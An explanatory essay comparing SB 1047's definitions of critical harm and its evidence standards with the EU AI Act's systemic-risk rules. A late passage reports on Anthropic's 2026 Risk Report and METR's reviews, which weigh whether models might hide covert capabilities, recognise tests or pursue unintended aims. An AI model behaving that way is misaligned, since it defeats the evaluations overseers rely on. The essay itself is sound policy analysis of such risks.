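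The California Legislature's text of 8 April kept this definition. It included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate them. It counted cyberattacks and criminal conduct by a model only if they caused $500 million of damage, so an attack on a hospital network that killed hundreds of patients but did little property damage could have qualified only under the open-ended clause.

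When the Assembly took up the bill in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed replacing "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout, partly because the bill had been alternating between the two terms and defining one by reference to the other. The committee also thought the "significantly more difficult" test excluded too many harms. Its example was a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife, so the model had not made the harm much easier to cause, and the bill might not have covered it. A single robot with a knife was unlikely to reach the harm threshold anyway, but the same reasoning could have excluded much larger attacks.

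Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the general test with an exclusion, which it called "imperfect", for publicly accessible information. One worry was that AI developers would in effect inherit the protections that Section 230, a federal law, gives to internet companies. Another was that some of the information online might itself have come from an advanced AI model. The final text only partly addresses this second worry, because it does not let a developer cite another covered model as a source but does not address cases where someone has copied a model's answer onto a public website.

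LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists further amended versions dated 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The August changes narrowed the definition of critical harm by replacing "enabled" with "materially enabled" and by excluding harms that did not result from the developer's own acts. They also widened it by adding a reference to an "ordinary person", so that information only specialists could find no longer counted as public.

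| | March 2024 | June 2024, committee's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | The same, if the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
| The model's own conduct | $500 million of damage from autonomous conduct that would be criminal for a human | Mass casualties or $500 million, from what would be a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million, with limited oversight, from what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
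| Link to the model | Harm significantly harder to cause without a covered model | Model caused or enabled the harm | Model caused or materially enabled the harm |
| Public information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if publicly accessible | Excluded if reasonably accessible to an ordinary person |

The amendments also separated the harmful event from its likelihood. The term "hazardous capability" had combined them by describing what a model was able to do. "Critical harm" describes only the event, and the final bill dealt separately with how likely that event had to be, mainly through the phrase "unreasonable risk".

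### The $500 million line

The cyberattack clause would not have covered an attack that did $499 million of damage and caused no mass casualties. A prosecutor could have argued that the attack was an "other grave harm" of comparable severity, but accepting that argument would have made the $500 million threshold meaningless.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm treated all harms that met its threshold alike, so a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would have counted the same as a cyberattack that did exactly $500 million of damage. A court could still have considered severity when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

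The dollar figure was to rise each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The bill had no such provision in April but included one by June. Without it, ten years of 3 percent inflation would have cut the threshold's real value to about $372 million, so the law would gradually have covered smaller harms.

SB 1047 did not define "damage", so it was unclear whether lost sales or a fall in a company's share price would count toward the total. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed an exemption for lost equity value among the amendments to SB 53. Another amendment exempted information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source, which is a narrower test than whether an ordinary person could have found it.

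Some past cyber incidents give an idea of the scale:

- NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide by a White House estimate, or twenty times the threshold. The shipping company Maersk, which had to close a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles, put its own losses at $250 million to $300 million.
- The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, came in February 2024, two weeks after Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion, or six times the threshold.
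- WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, cost the National Health Service an estimated £92 million. That was roughly a quarter of the threshold.

These totals include costs that might not have met the bill's definition, such as losses at companies with no connection to California's infrastructure. Still, human attackers have caused losses well above $500 million without advanced AI. Most cyberattacks cost far less, so the threshold would have excluded nearly all of them, but it would still have covered harms far less severe than the end of civilisation.

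The findings at the start of the bill mention weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons but no sum of money, and the Senate and Assembly committees' analyses repeat the $500 million figure without giving a reason for it. The figure stayed the same from March to August while the wording around it changed. Wiener or the sponsors may have had a calculation behind it, but none appears in these documents.

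### Objections to the threshold

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but thought the threshold was too high. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, it called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It argued that a developer should deal with a model that can help attack critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone can verify that the damage would exceed $500 million. It asked Wiener to remove the figure for cyberattacks and criminal conduct and to include property damage in the weapons clause.

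A test can show that a model is able to break into a copy of a hospital's network, but not whether a real attack would cost $300 million or $700 million. That depends on how many hospitals use the same software, whether they have backups and how quickly they respond. Developers would have had to estimate the economic damage in addition to testing the model, and two careful developers could have reached different answers.

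The institute's remedy would have removed the minimum, so a cyberattack that took a water company's billing website offline for an afternoon might have counted as a critical harm. The law would then have needed another way to separate minor attacks from serious ones. The Legislature added mass casualties to the clauses on cyberattacks and a model's own conduct, but it kept the $500 million minimum in both and never added property damage to the weapons clause.

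The bill's defenders saw a high threshold as an advantage. The campaign web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* emphasises that the bill was about models capable of "extraordinary harms". In response to fears about the burden on developers, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly wrote that the bill would ban the use of a model only in extreme cases, and that this was the "bare minimum" Californians should expect.

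Other supporters wanted to raise the threshold. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI regulation should mostly concern harms on the scale of 100 million deaths or an AI takeover. It expresses uncertainty about whether the restrictions are justified once a model could do $500 million of damage, especially if they prevent developers from publishing the weights of useful models. It proposes a tentative list of capabilities instead. A model would qualify if, for example, there was more than a 10 percent chance that it could double the speed of AI research, or allow a team of fewer than 20 moderately competent people to kill over a million.

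Several items on this list would be easier to test than a dollar total. A company can roughly measure how much faster its researchers work with a model, for example. The post also gives reasons for keeping a lower line: general caution, the difficulty of setting any threshold exactly, and the value of preventing smaller disasters. It adds that the difference may not matter much, because models that can do $500 million of damage in one incident might come only shortly before models that can double a capable country's power to conduct cyberattacks. The figure would then serve as an early warning, since a model that can carry out one such attack can probably carry out more.

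Some opponents thought the listed catastrophes were imaginary. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" and guard against every conceivable harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that leading researchers and the heads of AI companies had themselves warned of extinction. That fairly answers the claim that nobody serious held these fears, but it doesn't show how likely the harms were. The definition was also narrower than Chamber of Progress suggested, because a harm had to be very large and, outside the fourth clause, happen in one of three specified ways.

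### The open-ended clause and the harms left out

The fourth clause, which covered "other grave harms to public safety and security", worried people who distrusted the officials who would enforce it. In the comments on Mowshowitz's guide, one reader imagined the governor seeing a misleading picture made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and telling the Attorney General to shut it down as a threat to democracy. The reader thought the clause could easily stretch that far. The reply was that the bill named mass casualties and $500 million of damage, and that courts would hold the state to those words. The reader then raised a different concern, that state guidance on best practices would discourage developers from allowing controversial outputs. Another comment pointed out that non-binding guidance is much weaker than legal liability.

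The requirement of comparable severity makes the Grok example unlikely to succeed in court, but some uncertainty remains because the clause compares new harms with "mass casualties", which has no numerical threshold either. Deleting the clause would also have created a problem, because legislators cannot list every possible catastrophe in advance. Without the clause, the $3 billion radiological attack on the port would clearly have fallen outside the bill.

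Another reader objected to the "ordinary person" standard because ordinary people cannot write computer viruses, but many experts can. The reader feared that the bill would in effect outlaw useful coding models whose safeguards users could bypass, and suggested excluding anything a human expert could already do, at least for cyberattacks. Companies with insecure software would then have to fix it. But many would-be attackers are not experts. If a model gives thousands of them expert skills, the number of capable attackers rises even though no single attack is new.

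The definition also left out most of the harms that AI already causes. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* lists bias, false statements by chatbots, phishing and scams among the harms the bill did not cover. A model that helped employers discriminate against a million job applicants would probably not have caused a critical harm, however serious the effect on them. Both committees' analyses nevertheless discuss discrimination at length, and the Assembly committee's analysis opens with a letter from AI company employees that names inequality and misinformation alongside loss of control over AI.

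Wiener answered that the bill would "not address all of AI's risks and harms" but was a necessary step. The Legislature was also considering dozens of other AI bills that year, and one, SB 892, would have required the state's Department of Technology to set nondiscrimination standards. Dividing the work among several bills is reasonable if the others pass. Leaving discrimination to another bill also suits a law about the largest models, since a small, cheap model can discriminate as effectively as a $100 million one.

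## How much evidence of danger SB 1047 required

The definition of critical harm specified which disasters SB 1047 covered, but not how likely a disaster had to be before a developer had to act. The bill's drafters changed that standard twice in 2024. The March version let a developer avoid most of the safeguards if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model was dangerous. The June version required "reasonable assurance", and the final text required reasonable care to avoid an "unreasonable risk". The phrases sound alike, but a developer would have needed different evidence to meet each one.

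### Ruling out a hazardous capability

The version of 20 March let developers exempt a model by making a *positive safety determination*. A developer could make one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, the bill's early term for the ability to help cause one of the listed catastrophes. It also had to exclude the possibility that the model "may come close" to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that other people might make to the model after training.

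According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a developer had to decide before training whether it could already make the determination. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and give its reasons. If it could not, it had to adopt much the same safeguards that the final bill required before training, and follow state and industry guidance. It could then train the model, test it and try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, but had to certify every year that it was complying.

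Under SB 1047, a developer that wrongly cleared a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. A developer did not get this protection if it had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A problem counted as foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several expert bodies, had identified it by the time of release.

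Of the three standards, this one is the closest to reasoning from the worst case, because it depended on what a model might be able to do and hardly at all on whether anyone would use it that way. Suppose tests leave a 2 percent chance that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and that, if it could, there would be a 1 in 200 chance each year of someone using it to do so. The yearly chance of an attack is 2 percent of 1 in 200, or 1 in 10,000. Under the March draft, unless 2 percent was low enough to count as "reasonably excluded", the developer owed the safeguards, however rare attackers were and whatever the safeguards cost. Cost and likelihood mattered only afterwards, when the developer decided how strong to make the safeguards, which the bill required to be "reasonable" or appropriate to the risk.

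Still, the March draft was less cautious than maximin. The word "reasonably" would have let a developer disregard far-fetched possibilities, much as Gardiner's principle applies only to credible threats. The draft used something like worst-case reasoning to decide who had to take precautions, since developers that failed to clear a model had to adopt safeguards. But it prohibited training and release only if an unreasonable risk remained. That is a more ordinary balancing test, and the final text kept essentially the same one.

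Wiener told the committee that safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in existing models but had found warning signs that much larger ones might have them. He argued that without testing, nobody could rule out that the next generation would be dangerous. That is a reason for putting the burden of proof on developers, who have the models and can test them. The committee thought most developers would probably be unable to meet that burden before training a model.

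### From assurance to care

By June, the exemption in SB 1047 was called the "limited duty exemption" and was slightly easier to qualify for. A developer now needed "reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption. It reasoned that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain amount of computation were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the model's risks. The committee kept the phrase "reasonable assurance" but applied it to the protocol, which now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to name tests that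 would be sufficient to provide that assurance.

The bill did not define "reasonable assurance". Auditors use the term for a high but not absolute degree of confidence that a company's accounts are correct, and a court might have started from that meaning when interpreting the bill.

It is hard to say whether the June version was stricter than the March one. Developers had something easier to show in June, since a model with a dangerous capability might still pose no unreasonable risk if the developer guarded it well. But a developer that failed to show this faced worse consequences. Under the March version, a developer whose tests were inconclusive could install the safeguards and continue. Under the committee's amendments, a developer that could not write a protocol giving reasonable assurance was not allowed to begin training.

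In August the Legislature changed the bill's standard from assurance to reasonable care. The Legislature's final text required the protocol to specify measures that would fulfil the developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This moved the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. A company might run every sensible test, hire outside experts to look for dangers, and still be unsure what its model can do. Such a company may well have taken reasonable care even though it could not give assurance.

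The wording of the release ban changed too. In March it applied where there was an unreasonable risk that someone "may be able to" use the model to cause a critical harm. In the Assembly committee's version, the risk was that the model "can" cause or enable such a harm, and in the final text, that it "will" cause or materially enable one. Each change made the ban depend less on how someone could misuse a model and more on how likely harm was.

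| | March 2024 | June 2024, committee's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to show | That it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or coming close to one | Reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk |
| If it could not | Safeguards, more testing and yearly certification | No compliant protocol, so no training | A breach of the bill |
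| Does the likelihood of misuse count? | Not for the determination | Yes | Yes |
| Does the cost of precautions count? | Not for the determination | Probably, as part of what is "unreasonable" | Yes |
| When release was prohibited | Unreasonable risk that someone may be able to cause a critical harm | Unreasonable risk that the model can cause one | Unreasonable risk that the model will cause one |

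The final text still required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, but a negative answer no longer exempted the developer from the other duties. A senior officer also had to assess, in a yearly statement, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent such a harm.

Some provisions required much less evidence. A developer had to report a safety incident once it knew facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. An employee could report a model to the Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that it posed an unreasonable risk, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover. Requiring less evidence for a warning than for a ban makes sense because a mistaken warning usually does less damage.

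### The negligence formula

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of American negligence law. As the Senate committee noted, California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill applied this standard to an unfamiliar danger.

The best-known statement of that test comes from Judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board to look after it. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if

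B < P × L

or, in words, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss it would have prevented on average. This is the expected-value rule, used to judge conduct after the fact.

Danger A is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $50 billion, so P × L is $5 million a year. Under the formula, a developer could decline a precaution that removes this danger entirely if it costs $20 million, but would be negligent to decline it at $3 million. A precaution that only halves the danger reduces the expected loss by $2.5 million a year, so the developer could decline it at $3 million without being negligent.

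In the final bill, the Legislature applied a test that balanced likelihood, severity and cost, but only to harms severe enough to meet the bill's definition. Danger B, with its thousand small losses a year, would have stayed outside the bill even if preventing all of them cost only a dollar.

Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic. Jurors usually have to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and the formula is one account of what they should weigh. Under another traditional account, in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by legal scholars, a risk is unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it, so the benefits lost by not acting also count. SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable risk", so a court would probably have borrowed from this body of law. A developer could then have argued that its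 model's benefits to medicine or industry justified some remaining danger.

The release ban could still have applied to a developer that had acted reasonably. If a company had taken every precaution worth its cost, but its model's remaining danger outweighed its benefits, it could not have released the model.

The final text listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

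- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how thoroughly it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

SB 1047 listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called all of them "relevant but not conclusive". None required anyone to estimate a probability. A court could have compared two companies' safety protocols, or checked whether engineers ran the tests they had promised, without deciding whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

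The weakness of comparing developers with each other is that they may all be careless. Hand dealt with this problem in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugboats that went into a storm without working radios. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. SB 1047 did not make the comparison conclusive, so a California court could have ruled the same way.

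The March draft left less room for this kind of argument. It required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and any standards that experts in universities or nonprofits generally recognised. Industry groups complained that nobody yet knew what these were. The Senate committee agreed that the language was "arguably overly vague" and was also uneasy about how often the word "reasonable" appeared in the bill. The final text required developers only to "consider" best practices and official guidance, but it relied on reasonableness more than earlier versions had.

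### Objections in the Legislature

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce thought the March draft was impossible to comply with. The coalition read the bill as barring a developer from training a model until it had cleared the model, but a developer could clear a model only by testing it, which required training it first. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop the training of frontier models.

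The Senate committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, and the committee was right about the draft's wording. Before training, a developer had only to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, it put the safeguards in place and went ahead with training.

The Chamber of Commerce repeated the objection in June, almost word for word. The Assembly committee was more sympathetic and called it confusing to require an assessment of a model "before it exists", but it responded by abolishing the exemption. Industry groups had asked for a workable way to clear a model early, and this change removed the option of clearing one at all. The final text still required a protocol before training, which is less confusing because a company can describe how it will test a model that it hasn't built yet.

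Chamber of Progress's complaint about "speculative fiction" concerned the certification requirement. The group also objected that developers would have to guard against harms caused by other people who used their models. The complaint was partly reasonable as a criticism of the March draft, because a developer can only rule out possibilities it has thought of, and no set of tests covers every way of misusing a model that can write, program and answer questions about chemistry. It was less so for the final text, under which a developer could have argued that a scenario was too improbable to be worth preventing.

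Supporters argued that waiting for better evidence was itself dangerous. Hinton told the committee that forty years earlier, when he was training early versions of the algorithms behind tools like ChatGPT, nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the risks "very real" and wanted legislation "with real teeth". Bengio wrote, more cautiously, that AI systems beyond a certain level of capability "can pose meaningful risks" and should therefore undergo proper testing. Wiener cited the past decade's experience of letting a new technology grow unchecked before anyone had assessed its risks. The committee also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which predicted that regulation would "almost certainly" come too late if it waited for concrete harms.

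Hinton's point about surprise is a good reason to keep testing new models, but a weaker reason to believe in any particular catastrophe. If experts failed to foresee how quickly AI would improve, they may be no better at foreseeing which dangers it will bring.

The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's backers, quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had run early safety tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR thought that developers of systems more capable than the leading models of 2023 needed to check carefully whether those systems could copy themselves without help or cause catastrophic harm, because it was "no longer obvious" that they could not. This is evidence that developers could no longer assume their systems lacked these abilities, which is weaker than evidence that the systems were dangerous. It may have been enough to justify a rule requiring developers to investigate,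 but a ban on a particular model would have needed stronger evidence.

### The veto and the demand for empirical evidence

Unlike Chamber of Progress, Newsom (2024) disagreed in his veto message with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

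In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, but he probably wanted measurements of what models can do, how quickly that is changing and where the trend leads. He mentioned as better examples the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing against "demonstrable risks", his agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure, and more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month on "specific, known risks".

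Wiener gave the Senate committee an argument based on a trend. He explained that average performance rises predictably with the computation used in training, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. Because the largest models had used about 10^25 operations and were showing warning signs, he argued, it was prudent to test models above 10^26. This argument is thin because it doesn't show that dangerous capabilities appear at 10^26 rather than at some other point. Newsom's related complaint, that small models might be just as dangerous, is about using computation as the measure.

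The dispute involves both the evidence legislators should have before they pass a law and the evidence the state or the developer must present before a duty applies to a particular model. Newsom was demanding the first kind. The final bill already required a version of the second, because it prohibited releasing a model only if that model posed an unreasonable risk. A law can rest on incomplete evidence about AI in general and still require good evidence about each model.

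Newsom held that the state must act before a catastrophe and may act only on demonstrable risks. These positions are compatible, but together they narrow the cases in which the state can act. Before a catastrophe it has to rely on predictions, and someone has to decide which predictions count as demonstrating a risk.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined three ways of justifying a probability. Past cases can supply a frequency, as they do for house fires. A well-tested theory can supply a probability without past cases, as when engineers calculate whether a new bridge will hold. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and no such theory of it, which leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no good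 reason for governments to rely on that, because forecasters can build a record on frequent events but not on something that would happen at most once. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 0.01 percent could both look right for decades.

They still wanted governments to act, by choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They opposed restrictions on AI development that appeal only to people who already think the risk is high.

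Druzin and colleagues, who argue that states have a duty to act, start from almost the same premise. They write that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim that it is likely, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can discount it. They also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat that figure as a report of opinion.

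Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism matters most for rules that need a number, such as the negligence formula. If experts can give only a very wide range for the chance of danger A, nobody can tell whether the formula requires a $20 million precaution. A court applying SB 1047 could have avoided some of this difficulty by relying on the four considerations, which concern the quality of a developer's work. Some difficulty would have remained, because how much testing counts as thorough depends partly on how seriously one takes the danger.

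The March version of SB 1047 didn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to it. Its weakness was that a developer had to prove the absence of danger.

The criticism is also about extinction, while SB 1047's harm threshold was far lower. Cyberattacks costing more than $500 million have already happened, so we can reason from some past cases, though none shows how much a new model would add to the risk. There was no comparable record in 2024 for pathogens designed with a model's help or for models committing large-scale crimes on their own.

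### What the working group told Newsom

The experts Newsom asked to study frontier AI policy published their report in June 2025, after Narayanan and Bengio, among others, had reviewed a draft. They took no position on any bill, but they did answer the question about evidence of danger that the veto had left open.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy does not have to wait for observed harm. Evidence can also come from modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and comparisons with earlier technologies. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

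The working group adopted the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio. Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence and capabilities suddenly jump, they may be unprepared or too late to reduce the risk at all. Like that report, the working group grouped risks by the strength of the evidence. There was already clear evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. The evidence was "unclear but growing" for AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and for loss of control. Nearly everything that SB 1047 called a critical harm falls into this second group.

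Part of the case for acting early is historical. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that spread out of control, compromised 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had pointed out the weaknesses years before, but by the time governments took those weaknesses seriously, the insecure design was too widespread to replace easily. Oil companies also had projections of global warming decades ago. The working group reports that ExxonMobil's own models predicted the course of warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

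These examples show that a prediction can be good evidence and that the people who have such evidence may hide it. They are weaker as evidence about AI, because in each case the warning turned out to be right. A fair test would also include technologies that alarmed experts and then proved harmless. The nuclear comparison is also weak because physicists had an excellent theory from which to predict the explosion, whereas the working group itself describes the science of evaluating AI as immature.

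The group's recommendations are accordingly modest. It writes that the cost of inaction is "extremely high" if those who fear the most extreme risks are right, but it is uncertain whether they are. It advises governments to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Most of its proposals would produce more evidence: requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and collecting reports of harm after release. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since better information is useful whether the risk is large or small.

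The group also found that the evidence had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

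Anthropic's decision closely resembles the procedure in the March draft. The company could not rule out that its model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making weapons of mass destruction, so it applied the safeguards and released the model. It acted under its own policy, eight months after the veto. The March standard was therefore workable, at least for a company willing to accept the safeguards whenever it was in doubt.

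### Could a developer rule out danger in 2026?

Developers now publish much more about their models than they did in March 2024. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues at length that its models, including Claude Mythos 5, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It thinks that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Among the limitations it lists are that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

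METR, the nonprofit quoted to the Senate committee in 2024, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

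The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

The March standard concerned capabilities, so it does not match this dispute exactly. But one of its hazardous capabilities was causing $500 million of damage through autonomous conduct that would be criminal for a human, which is one way a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. A developer trying to clear such a model would have pointed to its limited capabilities, just as the reviewers did. It would then have had to show that the model was not close to having a hazardous capability, even with a safety margin and after experts had tried to bring out its worst behaviour. Doubts about whether the company's methods could detect a higher risk would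 have weakened its case.

The words "may come close" would have caused further trouble. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, examined the danger that AI could take over much of AI research. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Automating research was not a hazardous capability in the March draft. Still, early-warning thresholds are meant to show when a model is getting close to something dangerous, and here the company and its outside reviewers could not agree that the models were still below one.

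A developer in Anthropic's position would probably have failed the March standard with models that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk. It would then have had to apply the safeguards, as Anthropic chose to do in 2025 when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4.

Under the final text, agreement that the risk was low would have helped the developer but not settled the matter, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still be unreasonable. The quality of the evidence would also have mattered, because one of the four considerations was how thoroughly a developer had investigated its risks. The Attorney General could therefore have cited METR's criticism as a sign of too little care, but as the plaintiff would normally have had to prove that a reasonable developer would have done more. Under the March draft, by contrast, a developer that could not rule out the danger would have had to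 adopt the safeguards.

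## How the EU AI Act defines and regulates systemic risk

SB 1047's ban on release depended on how dangerous a particular model was. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties instead begin when a model is about as capable as the best models available. The Act then treats the model as dangerous unless the provider can show otherwise. The size of the danger and whether it is acceptable are considered later, mostly in documents that the providers write themselves.

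### A definition without figures

The definition of systemic risk builds on the term "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities on a level with the most advanced general-purpose models. In the text that the European Commission publishes, a systemic risk has four features:

- it is specific to high-impact capabilities;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market;
- the impact comes from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
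- it can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products.

The Act's definition of systemic risk does not specify a number of deaths or a sum in euros. Recital 110 comes closest to giving a scale, mentioning chain reactions that could affect an entire city, a whole field of activity or a whole community. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act that guide judges but do not bind them. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission writes of "large-scale harm", also without a figure.

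Because the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk gives no figures for harm, providers do not have to make the damage estimates that the Future of Life Institute objected to in SB 1047, but they get little help in deciding which harms are too small to count. A four-day blackout across several European countries would probably count and a two-hour blackout in one town might not, but the definition does not specify a cutoff between them.

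The EU list of harms is much wider than California's. Mass discrimination in hiring, which SB 1047 would probably not have covered, could count as a systemic risk in the EU because it harms fundamental rights and spreads through the companies that use the model. It might not qualify, though, because small models can discriminate too, so the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the AI Act's definition because they see no reason why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false statements should be systemic only when they come from the most advanced models. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, which reserves its systemic-risk duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That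 law has no general definition of systemic risk, but it lists four kinds that these services must look for: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public well-being.

Because the capability test compares models with one another, its threshold rises whenever the best models improve. Suppose a model released in 2026 can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and far better models exist by 2029. The old model is still as dangerous, but it no longer matches the most advanced ones. And if every model on the market were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities. The test identifies the models people know least about, which are not always the most dangerous. The Act reduces the problem of dangerous old models by adding a fixed compute threshold of 10^25 operations, because a model above that threshold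 stays above it when its competitors improve.

### How a model enters the upper level

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which providers and the Commission are supposed to assess with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

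The AI Omnibus of July 2026 did not change these routes. The European Commission marks amended passages in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and none are in Article 51 or Article 52, which sets out the procedure.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model has high-impact capabilities or it becomes known that the model will have them. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows this in advance, so the two weeks can start before the model exists. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date.

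For a designation, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that republishes the law, lists seven:

- the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
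- results on capability tests, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The figures in Article 51 and Annex XIII, 10^25 operations and 10,000 business users, measure a model's size and popularity, not harm. For example, a mediocre general-purpose model that 10,000 European companies use to draft contracts could not help anyone build a weapon. But a fault in it would reach all of those companies at once, and the Commission could take that into account. This kind of risk is closer to what economists mean by systemic risk in banking, where the failure of one institution spreads to the others.

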